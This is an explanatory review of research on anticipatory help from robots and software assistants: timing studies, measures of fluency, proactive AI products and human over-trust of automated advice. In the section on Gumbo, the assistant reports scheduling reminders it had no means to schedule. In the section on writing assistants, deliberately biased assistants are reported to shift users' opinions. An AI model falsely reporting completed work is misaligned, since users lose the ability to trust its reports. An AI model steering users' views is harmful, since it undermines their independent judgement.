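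*Prediction-Based Human-Robot Collaboration in Assembly Tasks Using a Learning from Demonstration Model* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with this gap. Six people fitted seats into a model car while a robot handed them the parts. In one condition, a neural network used camera video of the table to predict the next frames, and the robot fetched whichever part appeared in them. In the other, people named the part they wanted. Prediction saved 36 seconds on a job of three to four minutes, and people spent 34.5% less time idle.

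Some of that gain comes from the slowness of the spoken commands rather than from prediction. The commands went to a Google cloud service for recognition, and the robot began planning only when the text came back. Prediction saved about 6 seconds for each of the six parts, but replacing the spoken commands with buttons might have saved some of that time too. Zhang and colleagues also didn't time anyone working alone. The robot could lift only half a kilogram per arm, so people could presumably have picked up the parts themselves.

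The reactive robot in a comparison can also be a weak baseline. In *Coordinating Shared Tasks in Human-Robot Collaboration by Commands* (2021), a robot that strictly took turns with the person had the longest completion time and the most idle time. A simple alternative with a fast work cycle did almost as well as the new methods. Those methods would have looked much better if they had been compared only with turn-taking.

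Sometimes a person can't do the job alone, because a part is too heavy or they can't use their hands. Researchers can then only compare reactive help with anticipatory help, and that comparison is valid. It becomes misleading when researchers create the dependence themselves, by putting a part that anyone could pick up where only the robot is allowed to reach it.

### Order and measurement

People get faster with practice, which favors whichever condition comes last, so researchers vary the order. Three conditions can come in six orders, but many studies use a Latin square, a set of three orders in which each condition comes first, second and third once each. This balances the effect of practice but not of habits that carry over, because each condition, unless it comes first, always follows the same other condition. If anticipatory help always follows help on request, for instance, people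 may keep asking for things out of habit. Using all six orders avoids this problem, and 18 participants are enough for three people per order.

Completion time is the main result. Researchers of human-robot teamwork usually add several measures of fluency, meaning how smoothly the partners' actions fit together:

- human idle time, the share of the task the person spends waiting
- robot idle time, the same for the robot
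- concurrent activity, the share of the task in which both are working
- functional delay, the gap between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's

These help to explain a completion time but can't replace it. A robot that constantly brings things nobody needs has almost no idle time.

Experimenters also need to count errors, because a team can save time by working carelessly. They need to measure effort too, because a robot that saves no time may still be worth having if it makes the work easier.

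Studies should report the results for right and wrong predictions separately. In the example above, parts take 17 seconds on average, but one in five takes 29. Prediction errors cause only some of this extra time, because predictions tend to fail when the person hesitates or does something unusual, and those steps might have been slow anyway. Researchers can isolate the delay caused by errors by making some predictions wrong on purpose, at random moments.

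### Towers built from memory

Arreghini and colleagues' tower experiment included all three conditions. The tower had seven layers, each made of four toy bricks of one colour. Participants saw the colour sequence for only 30 seconds before they started. Three bricks for each layer were within reach, but the fourth was across the table, so people working alone had to stand up to get it.

In the on-request condition, a small wheeled robot fetched a brick or indicated the next colour when someone asked. In the anticipatory condition, it went to fetch the fourth brick as soon as the person had placed the first brick of a layer. It also flashed red and played the word "Error" when the person used a wrong colour. People could still ask it for the next colour.

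They were fastest alone, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. Their times did not differ significantly between the two kinds of help (p = 0.47).

The robot had no prediction software, so a mistaken prediction can't explain why it slowed people down. A person sitting three metres away secretly controlled the robot, and participants believed that this person was only monitoring the session. This setup, called a Wizard-of-Oz design, lets researchers study how people respond to well-timed help before anyone has built a machine that can provide it. Participants rated the robot's grasp of their needs at 6.7 out of 7 in the anticipatory condition.

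Arreghini and colleagues think people lost time waiting for the robot to move, whereas they kept going when they worked alone. The lead time was probably too short. After placing the first brick of a layer, a person had only two more to place before needing the fourth, and in that time the robot had to drive to the brick, grip it and bring it back. The hidden operator also had to notice the first brick and select the right action on a screen, which added the operator's reaction time to the robot's. Setting off earlier would have helped, but a brick that arrived before the person had chosen a colour would have revealed the answer to the memory test.

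The evidence that the two kinds of help did not differ is weaker than the evidence that working alone was better. With 18 people, a test like this has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 0.7 times its standard deviation across people. If that standard deviation were 20 seconds, an average saving of 10 seconds could easily go undetected. Each condition also had its own colour sequence, the same for everyone, so a harder sequence could have hidden a small benefit, though it is unlikely to explain the large advantage of working alone.

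People liked the help anyway.

| | Alone | On request | Unrequested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task was easy (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| The task was physically demanding | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| The task was mentally demanding | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| I felt in control of the outcome | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| The robot was too slow | – | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Preferred by | 1 person | 5 people | 12 people |

Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the robot to help without being asked, and 14 found this the most useful. Only one preferred to work alone, although that was the fastest way to finish. Most of the benefit they noticed was probably not having to get up seven times. They hardly found the robot slow. Their sense of control was about the same in all three conditions, though those who preferred to ask for help said they wanted more control.

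Participants misjudged their own accuracy. Working alone, they made 6 errors and thought they had made 12. When the robot helped on request, they made 10 and thought they had made 6. From a questionnaire alone, the on-request robot would therefore have appeared to halve the number of errors, when the number actually rose. The counts are too small to show that the robot caused the increase.

### Who should decide when help comes

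An older experiment tested a similar question but had no person-alone condition. In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016) had 18 people arrange objects on a tray with a PR2, a large two-armed research robot. In one condition, the robot moved an object only when the person said, "Robot, can you help me?" In another, it helped when the next expected step was overdue, which suggested the person was stuck. In the third, it helped whenever it could without getting in the way.

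People took longer when they had to ask the robot for help than when it helped whenever it could. They also waited the most when they had to ask, partly because a few of them had the robot do everything it could. However, the overall test across the three conditions was not significant for the simpler of the two tray tasks.

The most informative comparison is between the two robots that acted without being asked. The eager one made about half of all the moves. The cautious one usually made only one or two, and it had to make at least one because one object lay in an area that only the robot could enter. The cautious condition was therefore the closest to a person working alone. Yet the eager robot's extra moves made little difference to the total time, which Baraglia and colleagues attribute partly to people moving objects much faster than the robot.

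Participants probably worked more slowly than usual for two reasons. They had to record each completed step on a tablet, which gave the robot time to detect the change. Some also slowed down out of politeness. One woman wrote that with the cautious robot she worked more slowly than she would have without it, "to give it time to help". Holding back like this makes any robot look more useful, and only a condition in which people work alone would reveal the effect.

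In both Arreghini and colleagues' experiment and the 2016 experiment, about two-thirds of the participants liked unrequested help best, and a sizeable minority wanted to ask for help themselves. Arreghini and colleagues contrast their result with a 2017 journal article by Baraglia's team, in which they say most participants wanted to decide for themselves when the robot should help. But in the 2016 paper, 13 of 18 people ranked the eager robot first, and when asked directly, 12 preferred to let the robot take the initiative. Participants preferred having control only when the alternative was the cautious robot, which some called "lazy" and "hesitant".

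### Earlier evidence of a gain

*Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007) is an influential test of whether anticipation makes teams faster. Participants built ten carts in a computer game with a simulated robot. The person brought parts to a workbench, and the robot fetched the right tool and used it to join them. One group had a reactive robot that went for a tool only once the parts were on the bench. The other group's robot kept count of which tools had been needed after each stage of earlier carts, then chose the action with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of a wasted trip. After excluding five people, mostly for technical problems or not following the procedure, Hoffman and Breazeal compared 14 people who worked with the reactive robot and 13 who worked with the anticipatory one.

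| | Reactive | Anticipatory |
|---|---|---|
| Functional delay per cart | 14.6 s | 10.4 s |
| Functional delay, second half of the session | 14.4 s | 6.8 s |
| Time with both in motion | 23% | 32% |
| Robot contributed to fluency (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Robot seemed committed to the team's success (1 to 7) | 2.8 | 5.0 |

All these differences were significant, but the share of time people spent waiting did not differ, and the effect on completion time was uncertain. Each person's fastest cart was significantly faster with the anticipatory robot. The average and last carts were also faster, but not significantly. Comparing the fastest of ten attempts favors a group whose times vary more, even if its average is no better. Times did vary in this study, because several people kept changing their building order to find out how the robot worked. The screen showed a "best score" that only a well-trained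 robot could have achieved, which encouraged them to keep experimenting.

Hoffman and Breazeal expected longer sessions to show a clearer gain. In a pilot run with an experienced person who always built the cart in the same order, the time per cart settled at about 22 seconds with the anticipatory robot, compared with 27 with the reactive one. This is encouraging, but it comes from only one person.

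The experiment isolates anticipation fairly well, because both groups had the same robot at the same speed. The reactive robot was also a reasonable baseline, because it held on to a tool until it knew whether the next step needed that tool again. But the person had no access to the tools and so could not work alone, and the robot was simulated, so it never dropped anything or had to slow down near a hand.

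*Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) found a gain with a physical robot. Participants worked beside the robot both when it took the shortest path to its destination and when it planned its movements around them. They finished 5.57% faster when it planned around them, which saved about three seconds per minute of work. The person and robot moved at the same time 19.9% more, the robot was idle 17.3% less, and the person was idle 2.96% less. They were also 15.1% farther apart on average, and participants felt safer.

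Lasota and Shah's result suggests that a robot can keep out of someone's way without adding time if it chooses its path well. Keeping out of the way is often assumed to add time, as it did in Huang and colleagues' connector task. Lasota and Shah's finding concerns how the robot moves, not when it starts to help, so a robot could plan around people in this way and still wait for every order.

### Vision-language-action models trained on teamwork

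In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, the vision-language-action model used in Assistron and SAPS, on 100 demonstrations per task. In each, one person assembled something while another steered a robot to help. The model was never told what the assembler intended, so it had to learn from the camera images when to fetch a screwdriver and when to hand it over.

The model learned this well enough to finish the tasks, but it sometimes handed things over before anyone had held out a hand. Xu and colleagues traced this to how such models produce movements. Theirs outputs 16 steps at a time, carries out some of them, and then processes a new image. Suppose that in a recording the robot waits with a screwdriver and the assembler reaches out half a second later. The image at the start of that sequence shows a person who isn't ready, but the 16 steps already include the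 handover. From many such sequences, the model learns that a handover can follow an image of an unready person, so it sometimes performs one unprompted.

Looking again after every few steps reduces the problem but makes the movement jerky. Xu and colleagues' alternative generates 16 candidate sequences, favours those that stay near where the robot waited in the recordings, and pulls the arm gently toward that place. When the person gives a clear signal, few of the candidates stay near there, so the robot can still respond.

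Sixteen people assembled a toy radio with both versions. One version looked again after four steps, and the other after twelve, with the added correction. The twelve-step version was significantly faster and needed fewer resets by the experimenter, and 11 people preferred it, mostly because it was smoother. It also made more recoverable mistakes, such as failed grips, and bumped people's hands eight times, compared with once for the four-step version. The collisions were mostly light touches, but they are consistent with this version checking on the person less often.

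Both versions used the same trained model to anticipate, so the experiment compares two ways of timing anticipatory help. It can't show whether anticipating is better than waiting for a request, or whether either is better than working alone. Both versions failed about once per assembly, and participants rated the usability of both as below average.

### Visual proactivity

A robot can also influence a person's choice instead of having to predict it. In *Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026), 30 people carried an object toward one of four places in a room, where a wheeled robot would come to receive it. The reactive version of the robot steered toward the person's current position. The anticipatory version steered toward the person's predicted position 2.5 seconds later. The "proactive" version steered toward a point between that predicted position and whichever of the four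 places was nearest to the robot. The idea was that people would see where it was going and change their plans.

In 54% of the trials that ended at one of the two middle places, the person first headed for an outer place and then switched without the robot saying anything. In 30%, the robot gave way and followed the person, and in the remaining 16% it slowed down and asked which place the person wanted.

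The proactive trials took 8.3 seconds longer on average. Participants didn't seem to mind, since they rated the robot's speed as equally appropriate in all three conditions and rated the proactive version higher than the reactive one for contributing to performance and fluency. Bo and colleagues conclude that task efficiency improved, but that can only refer to how efficient the task felt.

The reactive and anticipatory versions differ only in prediction, so comparing them would isolate its effect. Bo and colleagues report ratings for both, several of which favoured the anticipatory version, but no times. Prediction is unlikely to have saved much time, because the robot, with a top speed of 0.35 metres per second, could move less than a metre in the 2.5 seconds that the predictor looked ahead. The proactive version doesn't isolate prediction, because it succeeds partly by persuading people.

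### When anticipation saves time

The robot's speed relative to the person's limits how much prediction can help. In the shelf example, a worker alone needs 13 seconds per part, so a robot that takes longer than that to fetch one can't make the team faster, even if every prediction is right. With 80% accuracy, the robot has to fetch a part in less than about 10.7 seconds. If it takes 8, the average falls to 9.8 seconds per part, and the predictions that didn't help with the slow robot save about a quarter of the worker's time. This may be why the tower builders were fastest alone. They could get the brick in a few steps, and better prediction would not have sped up the robot's gripper.

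Speeding up the robot helps only when someone is waiting for it. Xu and colleagues ran their model's movements 1.5 times as fast in two tasks. In one, the robot had to see which coloured block the person placed before it could fetch a matching one, so the person waited each time. The faster movements cut the average time from 71 to 63 seconds. In the other, the robot could usually pick up the next bolt or screwdriver while the person was still working on a toy chair. The faster version took 125 seconds instead of 121, a difference well within the normal variation, because anticipation had already removed most of the waiting. Anticipation therefore helps most where people now wait through a long robot movement that could have started earlier.

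An unpredictable partner delays the benefit of anticipation or prevents it. Hoffman and Breazeal calculated that their robot would start fetching a tool in advance from the fifth cart if a simulated partner always brought the same part next. If the partner brought that part only 70% of the time, waiting remained the better choice for 12 carts, longer than their participants' whole session. But if everyone always works in the same order, the robot can follow a fixed schedule and doesn't need to infer anything. Intent prediction can help most when people differ from one another but each is fairly consistent, like the workers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, who could fit the seats in whichever order they liked.

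The remaining factor is how much time a badly timed action wastes. Xu and colleagues' correction for premature handovers slowed their robot's average response to an outstretched hand from 285 to 403 milliseconds. The radio task has ten handovers, so the correction adds little more than a second to a job of about five minutes. In a separate check, the robot without the correction made an average of seven premature handovers while a person sat still for five minutes. Even if each of those took only a few seconds to sort out, they would waste far more time than the correction adds. For a device that has to respond within a fraction of a second, such as a car's brakes, an extra 118 milliseconds would be much harder to accept.

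## Software assistants that predict what the user wants next

A software assistant doesn't have to move anything, as a robot does, and can often show a prediction in less than a second. Most of the remaining delay therefore comes from the user reading the prediction and deciding whether it is any good. Most of these assistants now run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

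### Predicting words, edits and actions

The simplest assistants complete what the user is typing. A language model receives the text around the cursor, and the likely continuation appears in grey. The user presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), a paper on programming editors, defines three measures of success. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed completions that users accept, and the cancel rate is the share they actively dismiss, for instance by pressing Escape. The third is the share of all characters written that came from completions. None of them measures time. The acceptance rate correlates strongly with how productive programmers feel, but they can feel productive without finishing sooner.

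Programmers also spend much of their time changing code they have already written. If someone adds an input to a function, every line that uses the function may need to change too. *NES* (2025) describes a system that uses recent edits to predict the location and content of the next one, without any instruction from the programmer. The tests include code that should stay as it is, because a system that always proposed a change would interrupt people who had finished.

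Predicting actions across a whole computer is harder. In an example from *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), someone kept switching between a cricket match and the charts of a machine-learning experiment. One prediction correctly included the switching but ended with the person opening a recommended video and scrolling through the comments, when they actually went back to the charts.

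### From screenshots to an offer of help

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), Shaikh, Horvitz (who built LookOut) and colleagues document every step from watching a user to offering help. Their general user model is a collection of written statements about the user, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. An assistant called Gumbo uses these statements to decide what to offer.

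When the user clicks or types, the system captures the screen, and a vision-language model writes a description of what was there and what the user did. A filter then compares this description with earlier statements about the user's habits and blocks anything the user probably wouldn't want recorded, such as a banking password.

Next, a language model writes statements about what the observation suggests about the user and rates its confidence in each. If a friend's wedding invitation is on the screen, the statement that the user is invited gets a confidence of 1.0. The statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit is less certain and gets 0.4. Each statement also has a rate of decay, because some things about a user, such as being a doctoral student, stay true longer than others, such as fixing a particular bug.

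The system then looks up older statements on the same subject and revises them. In one example, it had recorded that a user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing. When the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the system changed the statement to "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised its confidence score from 6 to 10 out of 10.

Gumbo gathers related statements, such as that the wedding is in Chicago, the user has no formal clothes and money is tight. From these, the language model proposes five suggestions, one of which might be to search for cheap suit rentals. For each suggestion, the model guesses how likely the user is to find it useful, how much it would help if so, and how bad it would be to show it if unwanted or withhold it if wanted. Gumbo then applies Horvitz's break-even rule to these guesses to decide whether to show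 the suggestion.

Too many suggestions still got through. The rule treats each one separately, but a tenth suggestion within a minute is more annoying than the first, so Shaikh and colleagues set a limit of one per minute. Gumbo also starts on the suggested work when doing so has no irreversible effects. For example, it searches for suit rental shops and presents the results, but it doesn't order the suit.

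Shaikh and colleagues first tested the user model on email. Eighteen people gave it their last 200 messages and judged a sample of its statements. About 76% were accurate, including all those with the highest confidence. The paper calls the confidence scores well calibrated because their Brier score was 0.17. This score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. However, a system that gave every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18.

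Five people then ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days, and it only observed on the first day. This time 79% of the statements were accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 a system would get by always answering "50%". Most of the error came from underconfidence, which leads an assistant to withhold useful help rather than pester people.

Predicting what someone is about to do is different from accurately stating a fact about them, such as their occupation. Gumbo's suggestions are closer to prediction. Participants rated a quarter of them 6 or 7 out of 7, and said another fifth were on the right track but poorly executed. In one case, Gumbo reported that it had scheduled reminders, although it had no way to do so. Some of the poorer suggestions came too late, when the person was already finishing the task or had done it. The trial had no comparison condition, and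 the participants were all acquaintances of the researchers or of people they knew.

### Trials of unrequested help

Programming suits controlled trials because the assistant has access to the code and automatic tests can check whether it runs. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students write code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions unasked. The second assistant came in three versions. The standard version waited until the student had been idle for 5 seconds and left at least 20 seconds between suggestions. Another could also insert its suggestions into the code. The "persistent" version left only 5 seconds between suggestions and showed five at a time instead of three.

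In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 students wrote a small program with each of three assistants. One assistant only answered requests. The other two also acted without being asked, for example when the student ran the program, finished a block of code or did nothing for 30 seconds. One of these two also had a cursor that showed where it was working.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a five-day study of 15 professional developers using an AI assistant in their normal work. The assistant offered help when a request to the AI was vague, when the developer declined an edit the AI had proposed, and after the developer committed (recorded) a finished set of changes.

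| | Chen and colleagues | *Assistance or Disruption?* | Kuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | a chat assistant without access to the code | the same assistant, on request only | no control group |
| Effect on speed | 12 to 18% more tests passed in the same time | no significant difference; tasks took about 17 minutes | not measured, though 66% felt faster |
| Response to offers | 3.1 suggestions copied per task, or 2.1 with the persistent version | 53% of 398 taken up | 52% opened after a commit, 46% after a vague request, 31% after a declined edit |
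| Interruptions | 80 to 90% preferred unrequested help, but only 47% with the persistent version | 12% disruptive, 35% ignored | 62% dismissed after a declined edit |

Chen and colleagues' gain is the best evidence here that unrequested help speeds people up. But the ordinary chat assistant they used for comparison had no access to the student's code, which led one participant to call it "pretty useless", so some or all of the gain may come from access to the code rather than from not having to ask. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, the request-only assistant was a cut-down version of the same system, and students rated it about as aware of their actions as the other two assistants. Unrequested help saved no measurable time in that study, although a study of 18 people could easily miss a moderate saving.

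Students using the persistent version passed about 12% more tests than with ordinary chat, yet fewer than half preferred it. In the tower experiment, most people liked a robot that slowed them down. These results suggest that people's preferences are a poor guide to what makes them faster.

People also dealt with unrequested help more quickly. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, they spent about 19 seconds reading and using each unrequested response, compared with 34.5 seconds when they had to ask. Kuo and colleagues report 45.4 seconds for unrequested suggestions and 101.4 for requested ones. Both papers suggest that the unrequested help better fitted what people were doing, but there are simpler explanations. Many of the unrequested messages in the student experiment only acknowledged a finished block of code and offered further help, which doesn't take long to read. Professional developers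 may save their requests for harder problems, and Kuo and colleagues timed only suggestions that the developer accepted or copied.

The student experiment also shows how easily an assistant can misread intent. Its designers took a long pause as a sign that the student might be stuck, but students said they were usually thinking and wanted to try for themselves first. The designers also treated a new comment in the code as a possible instruction, but one student wrote comments as "helpful little notes for myself". Students took up offers more often after pasting several lines (73%) or running the program (67%). For the professionals, offers worked best after a commit. Declining an edit seemed to signal an unmet need, but one developer said the offer that followed felt "like advertisement". Opening an offer also did not guarantee good help, since only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions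 as reliable.

Other trials from 2026 had equally mixed results. *When May I Help You?* (2026) had 56 people solve puzzles in groups with a robot that used a language model. Among the 42 who already had experience with such models, those who got help only on request were faster on the first puzzle (776 seconds compared with 922) and the second (581 compared with 906). Those who got unrequested help were faster on the fourth (455 compared with 666). They may have learned to work with unrequested help by then, or it may have suited that puzzle better. Some of these differences could also be due to chance, because the comparisons covered several puzzles and a subgroup chosen by experience.

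An assistant can avoid interrupting the user by working while they are away. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) had 30 people judge written scenarios. They would accept correct help in 26.7% of cases when it competed with what they were doing, and in 97.8% when the assistant did the work overnight, even if they had to revise it in the morning. These are opinions about imagined situations, but they suggest that people object more to the timing of unrequested help than to the help itself.

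Working ahead still requires a good prediction. In a benchmark test, the system in *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) used idle time to gather information for needs it expected the user to have. It anticipated 703 of 1,572 predictable needs, which is less than half but far more than the 32 an earlier agent anticipated. It also reduced the user's effort by about 11%. Background work that wasn't aimed at a predicted need helped little, so most of the gain seems to come from prediction.

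### Reading, judging and repairing

Google's Smart Paste adjusts code after a programmer pastes it somewhere new. According to *Smart Paste* (2025), programmers accepted 45% of the tool's suggestions, and each accepted suggestion changed 22 characters on average. At five characters per second, typing those changes by hand would take 4.4 seconds.

Let a be the acceptance rate, t the typing time that an accepted suggestion saves, r the time it takes to read any suggestion, f the share of accepted suggestions that need repair, and d the time each repair takes. The average saving per displayed suggestion is then

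a(t − fd) − r

In an invented example, reading a suggestion takes 1.5 seconds, and one in five accepted suggestions contains a mistake that takes 6 seconds to find and fix.

| | Calculation | Seconds per suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Typing saved | 0.45 × 4.4 | +1.98 |
| Reading | every suggestion | −1.50 |
| Repair | 0.45 × 0.2 × 6 | −0.54 |
| Total | | −0.06 |

Across 200 suggestions, counting only saved keystrokes would give a gain of six and a half minutes, but the programmer would lose 12 seconds. A small change in the assumed reading time, to one second, turns that loss into a gain of about a minute and a half. The real Smart Paste may also save more than 4.4 seconds each time, because its changes can be scattered over several places that the programmer would otherwise have to find.

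Repair time is hard to measure because people often discover a mistake much later. Google checks how much of the added text remains after 30 minutes, and found that 58% did for Smart Paste and 54% for ordinary code completion. Programmers delete text for many reasons, so the deleted text wasn't necessarily all wrong, but counting accepted suggestions clearly overstates how much of the suggested text people end up using.

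Saving typing time may not shorten the task, because many people work out their next sentence or line of code while typing the current one. If the current line appears at once, they still need time to think. Longer suggestions can save more typing, but they take longer to check. Checking time also adds up, so halving the time it takes to read each message saves nothing if there are twice as many messages. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, the two assistants that stepped in did so about 11 times per task, or once every minute and a half.

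A prediction must also arrive before the user has moved on. Smart Paste takes 350 milliseconds, long enough for someone to type another character or two. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) reports a trial in which some programmers received next-edit predictions from a faster model. The typical delay fell by 39%, and the number of lines each person accepted rose by 9.6%, possibly because more predictions arrived in time to be useful. The acceptance rate stayed about the same. The trial did not measure how long people took to finish their work.

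The calculation favours help with things that are slow to write and quick to check, and people's behaviour is consistent with this. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people wanted an AI draft mainly when a message would take effort to compose. Urgency hardly mattered, although they ranked it as the most important factor. Assistants designed around these stated preferences did worse than those designed without them.

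### Suggestions that change what people write

When someone accepts a suggestion, the assistant may have predicted what they were going to write, or they may have had nothing in mind. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions. In 60 cases the writer already has a sentence in mind, and accepts the 18 suggestions that match it. In the other 40 the writer hasn't decided what to write, and accepts 20. The acceptance rate is 38%, but the assistant predicted an existing intention in only 18% of cases. Developers could separate the two kinds of acceptance by hiding a random half of the suggestions and checking how often people write the same thing anyway.

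The second kind of acceptance seems to be common. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed 1,291 writing sessions and found that people writing with suggestions at the cursor searched their memory less for their own ideas. Instead, they evaluated and elaborated on what the AI suggested.

Several experiments show that an assistant's suggestions affect what people write. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes earlier work in which people wrote more positive reviews when the suggestions leaned positive, and more negative ones when the suggestions leaned negative. It also describes an experiment in which Indian authors who used AI wrote about their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. Nobody had to design the assistant to do this, because a model that predicts the most common wording will draw people toward it.

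Suggestions can also affect what people think. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about a social issue with an assistant that favoured one side. When surveyed afterwards, their attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, and reports that it also occurred when people did not accept the suggested text. If so, acceptance rates do not capture all of the influence. Warning people about possible bias did little to reduce the shift.

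This result may not generalise far, because the researchers biased the assistant on purpose and recruited people online who had no stake in the text they were writing. A survey taken straight after the task can't show whether the change lasts. *When Stereotypes GTG* also cites research in which deep-seated attitudes, such as implicit bias, proved hard to change for long, so an opinion on standardized testing may be unusually easy to change.

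People's reliance on suggestions also depends on how they see the assistant. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), participants relied less on short autocomplete suggestions when the researchers presented the AI as having values. This is some evidence that people don't simply accept whatever the assistant suggests.

Users may also welcome an assistant's influence. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes an experiment in which a person secretly played the AI and offered suggestions while someone else wrote a story. The suggestions made the writers more creative, mainly by giving them ideas rather than text to copy. A novelist with no plan for the next scene may want this kind of help. But the assistant is then helping to form an intention, so the rate at which its suggestions are accepted is a poor measure of how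 well it predicts one.

### What assistants did unprompted in late 2026

By late 2026, the large AI companies were selling assistants that start work without a prompt. OpenAI announced an early example in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025). Pulse chooses topics based on the user's past chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar, then researches them and delivers updates. OpenAI argues that waiting for questions limits people to what they know to ask for.

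In September 2026, OpenAI followed this with "dots", which *OpenAI launches Dots, new 'always-on agents' you can assign tasks to* (Schoon, 2026) describes as agents that run continuously. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a dot can exchange text messages with its user but no one else, and when texting it uses the same memory and connected tools as in the ChatGPT app.

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list a research preview from 21 October of Claude Duet, an app in which the company's model Claude "works as a proactive agent". An earlier product, Claude Tag, joins a company's channels in the messaging service Slack. Quartz (2026) reports that it monitors the conversation, points out updates and completes tasks on its own, and that people can also assign it work by name.

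Some of these assistants act without predicting intent. For example, an agent that works all night on a task its user assigned is only following an instruction. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026), a review, notes that people often call reminders and recommendations proactive, although these work quite differently from a system that anticipates a user's goals. It adds that most evaluation methods come from systems that wait for commands, so they don't measure whether the help came at the right moment or whether the user felt in control.

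Most of these products also work over minutes or hours, where a faster reaction hardly matters. They can save users the effort of thinking of a request and putting it into words, which many may value more than speed. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the technology columnist Siegler (2026) found that Meta's assistant Muse still topped Apple's App Store six weeks after its launch, but that most people had no idea what to do with such assistants.

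## How operators come to over-trust predictions, and how to measure it

Users have less and less reason to check an assistant that is usually right. Psychologists have mostly studied this effect with aids that assess something outside the operator, such as an X-ray or an approaching aircraft, and rarely with machines that predict the operator's own next step. Designers of these machines therefore have to rely on research into over-trust of automated advice, some of which does not apply well to predicting intent.

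### Acting on a wrong cue and missing what the aid left out

Errors of commission can be nearly universal. In one flight-simulator experiment, every pilot followed a false alert's instruction to shut down an engine. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce an engine's power to idle after such an alert, not shut it down.

Errors of omission are harder to notice because nothing prompts them. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned of possible conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end of the session, considerably fewer controllers noticed a conflict than when they worked by hand.

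People can often make one of these errors and rarely the other. One aviation study found an omission rate of 55% and no commission errors, while two others found more commission errors than omissions. A test that only plants wrong cues will therefore miss omission errors.

An operator at a workbench commits an error of commission by using the wrench the robot holds out when the job needs a screwdriver. An error of omission can happen when the robot has always brought a torque wrench for the final tightening, and the operator has come to treat the wrench's arrival as the reminder to tighten the bolts. If the robot then fails to predict that step, the operator leaves the bolts loose.

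### Why people stop checking

Accepting a suggestion usually takes less effort than checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on annotations with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An operator may be similarly tempted to make do with the wrong tool once a robot has brought it, since that may be easier than sending it back.

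Complacency means monitoring a machine too little, and researchers long treated it as a separate problem from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and explained them with a single model based on attention. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for limited attention. An operator who trusts the aid looks less often at the information that could contradict it, or gives that information less weight. As long as nothing goes wrong, this seems to work, so the operator looks even less. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are susceptible too, and that neither problem is easy to overcome with training.

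The model implies that a run of successes is dangerous in itself, and there is evidence for this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a robot's predictions from 90% to 99% accuracy removes nine out of ten errors, but may leave the operator much less ready for those that remain.

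Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure increases over-trust, although we would expect it to, since it leaves operators less time to check predictions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on computer-assisted pathology, reports that earlier experiments had conflicting results, perhaps because the effect depends on the task.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Suppose a radiologist is 60% sure that a scan is clear, and an aid that is right 90% of the time reports a tumour. If the aid's errors are independent of the radiologist's, the relative likelihoods are 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for a tumour and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for a clear scan. A tumour is six times as likely, so the radiologist should follow the aid, even though this will sometimes lead to a wrong decision.

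A year before Parasuraman and Manzey's review, Alberdi et al. (2009) argued that when people make errors by following a computer's advice, the cause may be the ordinary difficulty of deciding under uncertainty, although they accept that complacency often seems the natural explanation. Whether someone uses the computer's help depends on how the particular case, the person's skill and the aid's design interact. On this view, a drop in accuracy when the aid is wrong doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Researchers also have to show that people follow the aid more than its record justifies.

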